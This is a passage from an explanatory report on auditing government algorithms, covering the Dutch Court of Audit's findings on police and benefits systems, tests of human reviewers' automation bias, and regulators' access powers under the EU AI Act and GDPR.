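| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Bias checks, privacy, IT controls | It makes no decisions about individuals, and the auditors applied the wrong law |

The Court chose algorithms that it thought were likely to have problems and that had a large effect on people or businesses, so its results don't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

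As the reply from the Benefits department suggests, separate controls for each algorithm can seem wasteful when an organisation already controls access to the whole IT system. The Court answered that algorithms need specific protection against changes to the algorithm and manipulation of its data. That seems right where many people have access to the system. For example, a list of 300 authorised administrators may be up to date and still not show which of them have any reason to edit the housing benefit rules.

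The state secretary for digitisation, who coordinated the government's response, called the Court's judgment "firm" and asked the departments to fix the problems. She also asked their information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use in the meantime. They said yes, and she accepted this. The decision may have been reasonable, since switching off an algorithm can do harm, as the Court acknowledged, but it relied on officers from the departments and agencies whose controls the Court had just criticised.

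### The police

The police objected more strongly than the others. Their Crime Anticipation System used past crime data to forecast the risk of incidents by area. Like the fraud agency's investigation files, such data can reflect where officers had looked. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that the police did not check for this bias.

In the Ministerie van BZK letter, the police replied that the system had no legal effects on individuals and that a person always checked its output. The first point has some merit, since a forecast about a district affects any one person less than a refused benefit does. Yet people who live in a heavily patrolled district are more likely to be stopped. An official checking a map of forecasts also can't see whether the pattern reflects crime or earlier patrols.

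The police also argued that the Court should have used the Dutch law on police data instead of the GDPR. That could have changed some of the privacy ratings, but it would hardly affect the finding that a bias check was missing, because that check falls under the norms on model and data. In its afterword, the Court called the replies of the police and the migration directorate worrying and suggested that the responsible minister ask both to address the risks.

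The audit did lead to one change at the time. The police had been collecting nationality data that the forecasts did not use, and after talking to the auditors, they decided to block certain data on arrival instead of removing it later.

The police phased out the whole system from 1 December 2025, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register. The entry attributes the decision to one of the police's regular evaluations. More than three years had passed since the audit, so it is hard to tell how much the Court's criticism contributed.

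### Audits since 2022

The Court has included AI in its annual audits since 2022. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen believe the audits have made organisations take privacy more seriously and document their data much better. They are judging their own employer's work, but they also report problems that remain. One organisation had a small team trying to finish more than fifty data protection assessments. There is also no standard way to deal with bias, which makes it harder for auditors to say what an adequate control would be.

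In 2025 the Algemene Rekenkamer examined an algorithm at UWV, the employee insurance agency, that looks for people who may be unemployed through their own fault. In May 2026 it audited the police again, this time examining iTrechter, software that searches sensor data for suspicious behaviour. Cameras along motorways read number plates, and the software compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour. When a vehicle matches a profile, officers decide whether to act on the hit, but they can't use their powers based on one hit alone.

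The Algemene Rekenkamer tested iTrechter against 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year. The team that uses the profiles often discusses them with the people who build them, so errors get corrected quickly.

The auditors also found several weaknesses:

- The police had not written a data protection impact assessment, although the law required one. They had not written one for the Crime Anticipation System either.
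- For some profiles, they had not properly explained why they needed the data. Their procedure also did not deal with indirect discrimination, where a profile describes behaviour that is more common in one group.
- The software was outdated and could fail beyond repair. The police had been planning to replace it for five years.
- They did not record what happened after a hit on the profiles that the auditors examined.

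Because of the last weakness, nobody can tell how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those led to anything. The police consider iTrechter very valuable, but without these figures nobody can compare its benefits with the number of innocent drivers it causes officers to stop. The Court did not list iTrechter among the shortcomings it recorded against the justice minister that year.

### The 2024 survey and the incentive to rate risks low

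Audits this detailed can cover only a few algorithms, and the Court first has to know which algorithms exist. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems. They reported 433 that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 120 were in regular use, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). NL Times (2024) reported that the survey left out military and intelligence systems, as well as civil servants' ad hoc use of programs such as ChatGPT.

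The organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of the systems. For 35% of those in use, they didn't know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because they had never set any goals. Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register. The register therefore covered fewer than a fifth of the systems in regular use, even if all 22 were among them.

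The organisations themselves rated most of the systems "minimal risk". Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system has to meet extra conditions, so choosing a lower category means less work for the organisation. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, vice-president Ewout Irrgang said, "There's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk". He called for some form of oversight and control over these ratings.

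Rating a system's risk too low also makes the error harder to discover. Suppose the fraud agency describes its model as a tool for sorting the office's workload and rates it as minimal risk. It then does not have to produce much of the documentation that would show an outsider how the model affects claimants. Bodies that can access only documents required by the AI Act could therefore request less. The fraud pilot at the US Small Business Administration was a similar case.

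The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how often organisations act on it. The Court relied on what they reported and published no ratings of its own for comparison. Many of the low ratings are probably correct, because about two-thirds of the systems mainly support internal work, such as turning speech into text, and have no direct effect on the public. Outsiders could find out more by rating a random sample of the "minimal risk" systems, starting with those used for inspection and enforcement.

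### What documents and interviews leave out

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) based its ratings on documents, interviews and what auditors observed during the interviews. Most organisations also let the auditors see their models, and the Court reports that it could explain in broad terms how these models worked. The Court could not rule out that some of the algorithms were biased, because the organisations had mostly not checked for bias. It recommended that the organisations compare outcomes between groups, which is a kind of direct test.

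An algorithm that passes the audit has controls against the risks in the framework. This is good evidence that it is managed carefully, but weaker evidence that its decisions are right. For example, the Court did not establish how often the algorithm for assessing medical fitness to drive makes mistakes.

Auditors who work this way often find that a figure is missing but cannot supply it. Several organisations assumed their software worked because it produced no error messages. The auditors could report that nobody compared the number of cases going in with the number coming out, but they could not tell how many people had dropped out along the way. At the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, nobody had analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so it remained unclear whether the agency had decided those applications correctly. Such findings are still useful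 if the organisation then produces the figures.

The method can also be too harsh, because an organisation may protect its algorithm well and still fail the audit if it can't prove that it does. The Social Insurance Bank made roughly this argument when it said that its ordinary procedures for managing software already covered the risk of unauthorised access. Testing who could log in and change the algorithm would have settled the matter better than an exchange of letters.

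Reviewing documents works best when the problem is visible in an algorithm's design. The Benefits department had used a model since 2013 to choose which applications staff should check by hand, and nationality was one of its variables. An auditor could have spotted that quickly from a list of the variables. The Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was discriminatory, and the department stopped using the model in July 2020. The Court had initially picked the model for its 2022 audit but dropped it because it was no longer in use. If the model had relied on postcode and income instead, an auditor would have had to examine its outcomes to tell whether it treated groups differently.

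Documents are also a poor guide to what officials do with an algorithm's output. The identity-data office, the Enterprise Agency, the Social Insurance Bank and the police all defended their algorithms partly by saying that a person checks the results. Auditors can confirm that a procedure includes this check. At the Enterprise Agency, they learned from interviews and process documents that the software also advises officials on what to look at, such as contradictory data in an application. This helps officials work quickly but may draw their attention away from other errors. Finding out whether they would notice a wrong flag requires testing the officials as well as the software.

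## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

A human reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong recommendation or by rejecting a right one. An outsider with the necessary records can measure how often each happens.

### What the override rate hides

The override rate, the share of an AI system's recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to get. Some regulators treat a very low rate as a warning sign. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

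Suppose a benefits agency's model recommends approving or refusing each of 10,000 applications, and 500 of its recommendations are wrong. Reviewers override 300 recommendations, of which 100 were wrong:

| | Reviewers accept | Reviewers override | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Wrong recommendations | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

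The reviewers increase the number of errors from 500 to 600, although their 3% override rate might suggest that they are paying attention. They catch only 100 of the original 500 errors (20%), leaving 400, and add 200 of their own, since overriding a right recommendation here always produces a wrong decision.

The same 3% override rate could leave very different numbers of errors. If all 300 overrides had been correct, 200 errors would remain, and if none had, there would be 800. Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct, which the override rate doesn't show.

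Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish detecting errors from the more demanding goal of "synergy", which at its best means people and AI together do better than either alone. These reviewers detect some errors, but the model would have made fewer mistakes on its own.

### Five tests and the records they need

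| Test | Records needed | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override log | Each recommendation, the reviewer's decision and reason, and who the reviewer was | How often reviewers disagree with the model, and in which cases | Doesn't show who was right |
| Time per case | When the reviewer opened and closed each file, and how complex it was | Whether reviewers had time to read the file | Some cases really are quick |
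| Second review of a random sample | The full file as the first reviewer saw it | Errors that reviewers missed and errors that they added | Slow, and experts may disagree |
| Planted errors | Test cases with known answers, and a list of where they went | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier or harder than real ones |
| Outcomes with and without review | The recommendation before review, the final decision and the correct answer | Whether review reduces errors overall | The correct answer may never emerge |

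An override log is more useful when the auditor breaks it down by official. If one official overrides 15% of recommendations and a colleague with similar cases overrides none, at least one of them is probably doing the job badly. Time stamps can also show that an official could not have reviewed the files, for example when forty long ones are closed in ten minutes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that experts look at time stamps for signs of inattention. A long review time is weak evidence of attention, since the official may have left the file open without reading it.

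In a second review, experienced officials decide a sample of cases again. They should not see the model's recommendation or the first decision, because either could sway them. The sample has to be large. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the auditor would need about 1,000 random cases to find fifty errors.

The sample should also include cases that never reached a reviewer. If officials see only the claims that a fraud model flags, they cannot catch the fraudulent claims it misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reviewers see, however competent they are.

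Planting errors is quicker, because the auditor knows the answers in advance. The auditor prepares realistic files with wrong recommendations, mixes them into the ordinary workload and makes sure that no decision on them takes effect. Suppose reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, a rate of 20%. The 95% interval, by Wilson's method (a standard formula), is about 11% to 33%. The auditor can be fairly confident that reviewers miss most errors of this kind, but can't tell whether they catch one in eight or three in ten. If reviewers caught 40 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 15% to 26%.

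These intervals assume that the planted cases are independent tests. If two officials handled all fifty, the auditor would learn little about their colleagues. The test also doesn't measure the errors that reviewers add. In the example they override about 2% of correct recommendations, so the auditor would need several hundred correct cases to estimate that figure. Reviewers can also dismiss a correct warning. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food-assistance payments, allows for reviewers who fail to confirm or correct an error that the AI has flagged.

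To compare outcomes with and without human review, the agency must save each of the model's recommendations before an official sees it. A better test uses closed files, so that no current claimant goes without a review. The auditor randomly assigns these files to officials working either alone or with the model, and also records what the model would have done by itself. The test includes officials working alone because the agency would rely on them again if it dropped the model.

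### Deciding what counts as an error

Every test that measures errors needs a correct answer to compare with. The correct answer is easy to establish if the model misread a claimant's income, and much harder if the question is whether a decision was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment tool whose supplier promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed the supplier's target, but the employer may still think the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the supplier's percentage.

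An auditor should settle what counts as an error before looking at the results. Otherwise the agency can defend any missed error as a matter of judgment.

### Automation bias

People who work with automated systems often rely on them too much and discount information that contradicts them, a tendency known as automation bias. Green distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system gave no alert.

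One of the clearest experiments involved mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other forty, twelve were wrong. The share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

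| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 30% of those after the first ten were wrong, probably a much higher share than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. The figures are therefore a poor guide to error rates in hospitals, but they show that experts can follow bad advice in their own field.

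Other experiments found smaller effects. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians described in *From model failure to system harm*, diagnoses became less accurate by 11.3 percentage points when the AI was systematically biased. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people abandoned their first answer for wrong advice from an AI at a rate of 9.0% in a sample of the general public and 3.9% at West Point, the US military academy. These rates may be low partly because participants had to answer before they saw the advice. Green mentions evidence that this order helps people use algorithms better.

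The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the model easier than overriding it. An agency could balance the effort by also asking for a short reason for some acceptances.

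Reviewers need to be tested, because their stated trust in a system does not reliably show whether they catch its errors. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI and followed correct advice more often than wrong advice.

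The studies may disagree partly because they tested different kinds of people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all tested experts on work that fitted their jobs. Other studies of experts doing such work did find automation bias, but in a much weaker form. An auditor should therefore test an agency's own staff on their usual cases, since a figure from the literature could overstate or understate their bias.

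### Professionals with a fair and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran the experiment in three steps:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people acted as applicants for jobs or loans. They did sums for five minutes, then decided how much of a borrowed amount to pay back.
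2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. "Generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. "Fair" models left out gender and nationality.
3. The researchers asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair one and 477 had a generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen had performed.

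The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI, which strongly favoured men, led them to discriminate against women and against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

This happened even though the professionals often ignored the AI. When it graded one applicant clearly higher, they still chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would have seen reviewers overriding the AI often and could have missed the discrimination.

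The researchers had also warned participants that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but this was evidently not enough. The generic models were also more accurate than the fair ones in the researchers' tests (about 91% against 85%), so an auditor who counted only wrong predictions would have preferred the discriminatory system.

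The setting was artificial, with payments of a few euros and no rejected applicant who could complain. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described pressures the experiment left out. They tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

### The steps around the model in Barcelona

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, one person saw one recommendation and made a choice. A real process can have many more steps, as Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a platform that the agency buys from a supplier. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022, and mapped seven stages:

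| Stage | Who or what shapes the result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer sends a vacancy | Employer | A procedure for checking its requirements |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | Agency | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Analyst | The terms chosen |
| 4. The platform searches | Platform and analyst | The matching method and the filters used |
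| 5. The platform returns profiles | Platform | Who was left out |
| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for including or excluding people |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on what happened next |

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. The ratio is 0.786, just below 0.80, a common US benchmark for possible discrimination. For full-time jobs the rates were 9.00% for women and 11.87% for men, while for part-time jobs they were nearly equal.

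Comparing the candidates matched to a vacancy with those shortlisted comes closest to testing the analysts. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. This drop is a good reason to investigate the shortlisting, but it doesn't prove that analysts discriminated, because Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications or experience and 24% of all records lacked the candidate's gender.

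Barcelona's analysts make choices both before and after the software recommends candidates. An analyst who types a narrow job title or filters by age or sex can exclude people before there is any recommendation to override. The agency kept no record of search terms, filters or excluded candidates, so the audit could not separate the platform's effect from the analysts'. The agency would have had to save each search and the profiles it returned, not just overrides, so that an auditor could change one search term and see who appeared.

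An audit's findings also depend on when it is done. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. But the overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which leaves less room for a gap, so it is unclear how much fairer the process became.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

The AI Act deals with human reviewers in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

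- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

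The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also keep the automatic logs that they control for at least six months. Six months is short for an audit of benefit decisions, since an appeal that reveals the correct answer could easily take longer. The logs may also leave out what the reviewer did.

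These rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in fields such as employment and law enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original date was August 2026. Late technical standards contributed to the delay, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14, which requires effective oversight, with Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording concerns only whether a person took part in a decision. But Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch, and there is no agreed threshold for effectiveness. A regulator who learned that reviewers catch 20% of errors would still have to argue about whether that is enough. The regulator could more easily argue that oversight is ineffective if it increased the number of errors,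 as in the worked example.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty concerning automation bias falls on the supplier, which controls the screen design and instructions, but the organisation using the system controls workload and training. They think the law can be read as requiring both the supplier and the organisation to make reviewers aware of the bias. They also argue that a notice is not enough, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment supports this.

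Proving a breach would be hard, because a single bad decision doesn't show whether automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a review process as an experiment would usually cost too much, so courts would rely on experts who read records and time stamps. Planting errors during normal work would probably cost less, and would give those experts stronger evidence. For checks on documents, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions, including whether reviewers can correct outputs outside a fixed list of exceptional cases.

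### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress officials' discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input without defining it. He argues that nearly all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can do what the policies ask, and that most research suggests people cannot do so reliably. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. Judges in several US jurisdictions, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants and were often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

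Second, Green argues that the promise of human review makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, then shifts the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the suppliers chose to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the investigators.

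Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, by showing that the use is acceptable in principle, that the algorithm is reliable and that staff can oversee it. To test whether staff can oversee it, researchers would run experiments with lay people and then with practitioners. The agency would go ahead only if the results suggested that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would also have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body, much as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the city council's approval for surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

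Putting the burden of proof on the agency seems right, since it chose the system and holds the records. The experiments with lay people are a weaker part of the plan. They are quick and can reveal a confusing screen, but they could overstate automation bias among trained staff. Studies of online workers seem to find more of this bias than studies of experts doing their own jobs. Laboratory tests of either group also leave out the pressure of a full caseload.

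Testing reviewers cannot resolve Green's objection about legitimacy. If officials caught every false match in a facial recognition system, people could still question whether the police should scan crowds at all. Green thinks better reviewers could even make such a system harder to oppose.

### Why keep reviewers

Green doesn't want agencies to run algorithms without human reviewers. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Reviewers can also have information that the model lacks, for instance that a claimant's income dropped last week. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, studied lending and concluded that ambiguous cases need human judgment.

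Simply counting errors can also undervalue reviewers, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the 100 errors they caught in the worked example were all wrongful refusals, and the 200 they added were all payments to people who narrowly failed to qualify. The total number of errors would rise, but 100 people in need would get their money. An agency could reasonably accept that exchange if it did so knowingly.

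Better design can help reviewers catch an AI's errors. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people choosing which legal provision applied to illegal online content. It compared a conventional AI that explains its advice with "evaluative" AI, a design meant to help people weigh the evidence for and against different options. When the AI was wrong, the evaluative design raised the share of correct choices by 28 percentage points.

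An agency can also try to reduce the errors that reviewers add. In the worked example, a second official could check each of the 300 overrides before it took effect. If that official stopped three-quarters of the wrong overrides and a tenth of the right ones, reviewers would correct 90 errors and add 50. The total would be 460 errors, fewer than the 500 the model makes alone.

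## Legal powers to demand documents, tests and source code

Reviewers need an agency's cooperation to plant errors in its caseload or decide a sample of its files again. An agency that expects an embarrassing result may refuse, and so may the company that supplied its software. The law that gives reviewers their powers then determines what they can demand. An EU market surveillance authority can get documents and data fairly easily, but must meet two conditions before it can see source code. A data protection authority doesn't face those conditions if its inquiry concerns personal data. GAO can demand an agency's records and sue for them, but only if the records exist.

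### Documents and data under the AI Act

The AI Act uses many of the powers of market surveillance authorities, which mostly check physical products such as toys and machinery. Member states must give the job of overseeing AI in policing, migration and the courts to the data protection authority or a similarly independent body. They have more choice over who oversees AI in benefits.

The European Commission's *Article 74*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, grants these authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data. Access can be remote, and the authorities may request only what is relevant and necessary to their tasks.

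The provider must give this access. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. This is usually the supplier, but if the benefits agency built its fraud model itself, the agency is the provider. The authority also has general powers over everyone the Act covers, including "deployers", which are organisations that only use a system.

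*Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on explaining AI systems from partial information, points out that access to data normally doesn't include full access to the model or let a regulator test it on new cases. That is a fair reading of the paragraph on data, but the authorities have other powers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists those in the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which include making unannounced inspections, entering business premises and acquiring product samples to reverse-engineer. Article 74 allows authorities to inspect and take samples remotely. A "sample" of a fraud model would presumably be a working copy or a test account, which an authority could use to submit invented claims and see how the model scores them.

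### Source code as a last resort

To see source code, the authority must send a reasoned request, and two conditions must hold:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests, audits and checks that the provider's data and documentation allow, or these have proved insufficient.

The word "or" makes the condition about earlier checks less strict than it looks. An authority that has run one well-chosen test and can explain why the answer is still unclear shouldn't have to run more.

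The condition about need is stricter. The requirements in question concern matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, so a general suspicion of discrimination isn't enough. However, providers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. An authority that suspects the fraud model of discriminating would therefore have to present this as a question about the provider's data.

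Even a successful request may not include a trained model's weights, its most important part, because Article 74 doesn't mention them. Annex VII of the Act does give access to trained models and their parameters, also as a last resort, to notified bodies that check certain systems before launch. A supplier could therefore argue that lawmakers left weights out of Article 74 on purpose. The authority could reply that the weights are part of the product it may inspect and sample. The authority's reply seems better, since nobody can reproduce a score without the weights, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

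MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes other draft EU rules that are more explicit. They would let the Commission inspect the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure of general-purpose models, which are large models with many different uses.

The Commission's AI Office also supervises some finished systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. If the benefits agency uses such a system to summarise files, the AI Office supervises the supplier and the national authority supervises the agency. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets the AI Office order operators to give it access to their systems and explain them. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that does not comply with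 a binding request for information. When an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist.

### Confidentiality

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, in the information they obtain. It governs how officials treat information they already have, so it is a poor reason for a supplier to refuse to send any. Recital 167, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists the effective implementation of the Act among the interests to protect, alongside trade secrets.

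In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci (2025), a lawyer in Malta, predicts that companies will use secrecy claims to stall anyway. He argues that a company can make such a claim with little evidence, leaving the authority to fight for each document. The powers in Article 74 did not yet apply when he wrote. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim, after which the authority would automatically see the material in a secure setting.

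EU case law gives authorities some help when a company claims trade secrecy. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a data protection case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority or court, not the company, must weigh such a claim case by case. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, would apply the same approach to the AI Act. The company would have to substantiate its claim, and the authority would decide and record reasons that someone could review. They mainly discuss public summaries of the data used to train general-purpose models, but their argument seems at least as strong for Article 74, where the authority receives the information in confidence.

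### What the 2026 amendment did to Article 77

The European Commission's *Article 77* still prints the original rules for fundamental rights authorities such as equality bodies, and *Article 77* on another website sets the old and new versions side by side. They differ as follows:

| | Original | As amended in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | Not specified, so a body could ask the provider or deployer directly | The market surveillance authority |
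| What the body can get | Documentation created or maintained under the Act | Information as well as documentation |
| Which systems | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, employment and policing | No such restriction |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language, in machine-readable electronic form |
| Market surveillance authority's part | The body informs it of the request | It must give access without undue delay, and ask the provider or deployer for the material where necessary |
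| Technical testing | On a reasoned request, if the documentation is insufficient | Unchanged |

The new first paragraph refers clumsily to information "created or maintained from the relevant market surveillance authority", which someone could read as covering only files that the authority already holds. The next paragraph rules out that reading by requiring the authority to obtain information it doesn't have.

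Human rights organisations objected mainly to routing requests through the authority. IHREC, Ireland's equality and human rights body, warned in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) that the authority would become a gatekeeper, causing delay and perhaps filtering information. IHREC welcomed another part of the amendment, then still a proposal, that would remove the Annex III restriction. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* complained that rights bodies would be less able to request information directly from companies and public institutions. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups on the final text, makes a similar objection and singles out police and migration systems.

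The amendment preserves any power a body has under other laws to ask operators directly, so the loss is smaller than some of this criticism suggests. A data protection authority loses very little. An equality body's position depends on its national law. Two EU directives from 2024 require member states to give equality bodies effective rights to the information they need to establish discrimination, so a country that has implemented them properly should already allow direct requests. Where national powers are weak, having to request information indirectly could matter a great deal.

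This may even have some benefit, because a foreign supplier might ignore a letter from a small equality body but would be less likely to ignore an authority that can take its product off the market. The authority must also inform rights bodies when it receives a report of a serious incident involving a breach of fundamental rights law, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's copy of the Act's enforcement rules.

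### Powers without the paperwork

The powers in Articles 74 and 77 have applied since 2 August 2026, but most of the duties that would give reviewers something to read have not started. The European Parliament and Council delayed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out what their providers and deployers must do:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 74 and 77 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
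| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

An equality body can ask for documentation on a benefits system, but until December 2027 the supplier doesn't have to write the technical file that the Act will require. An authority can demand source code only to assess conformity with the high-risk requirements, so it has nothing to assess until they apply. In the meantime, authorities can investigate possible breaches of the Act's bans on certain practices. Most of these bans have applied since February 2025.

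Article 111 gives systems that public authorities already use more time to comply. A system launched before the high-risk duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The original Act had the same deadline, but postponing the high-risk duties lets more systems benefit from it. An agency that starts using a new benefits model in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply. EDRi fears that providers will rush systems out before the cut-off.

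Under Article 111, the Act, apart from its bans, applies to operators of older systems only after a significant design change. A supplier could therefore argue that it doesn't have to answer requests under Article 74 until the design changes or the 2030 deadline arrives. What counts as a significant design change is also unclear. Retraining the fraud model on different data might count, but lowering its threshold probably wouldn't, even though that puts more honest people under suspicion.

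Some countries may have had no national authority to write to. The amending regulation gives the late establishment of these authorities as one reason for the delay.

A supplier can also decide that its system isn't high-risk because the system does only minor or preparatory work. The supplier must still enter the system in a public EU database and document its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see. But EDRi points out that the public entry no longer has to give those reasons or list the countries where the system is on sale. An equality body could find the entry and still not know whether anyone in its own country uses the system.

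### Data protection authorities

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority demand information without these delays. The authority can order an organisation to provide any information it needs for its tasks. It can also carry out audits, obtain all the personal data it needs, and enter premises to examine equipment, subject to national rules on procedure. Its requests must be proportionate, but the article doesn't require it to try other sources before asking for source code. If the authority needs the fraud model's code, weights or settings file to investigate how the agency uses claimants' data, it can ask for them at the start.

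These powers cover controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data for them. The benefits agency is a controller. Its supplier is a processor if it hosts the model and receives claimants' files, but probably neither if it sold the software and has no access to the data. In that case the authority can demand only what the agency has, which might be a working program without readable source code.

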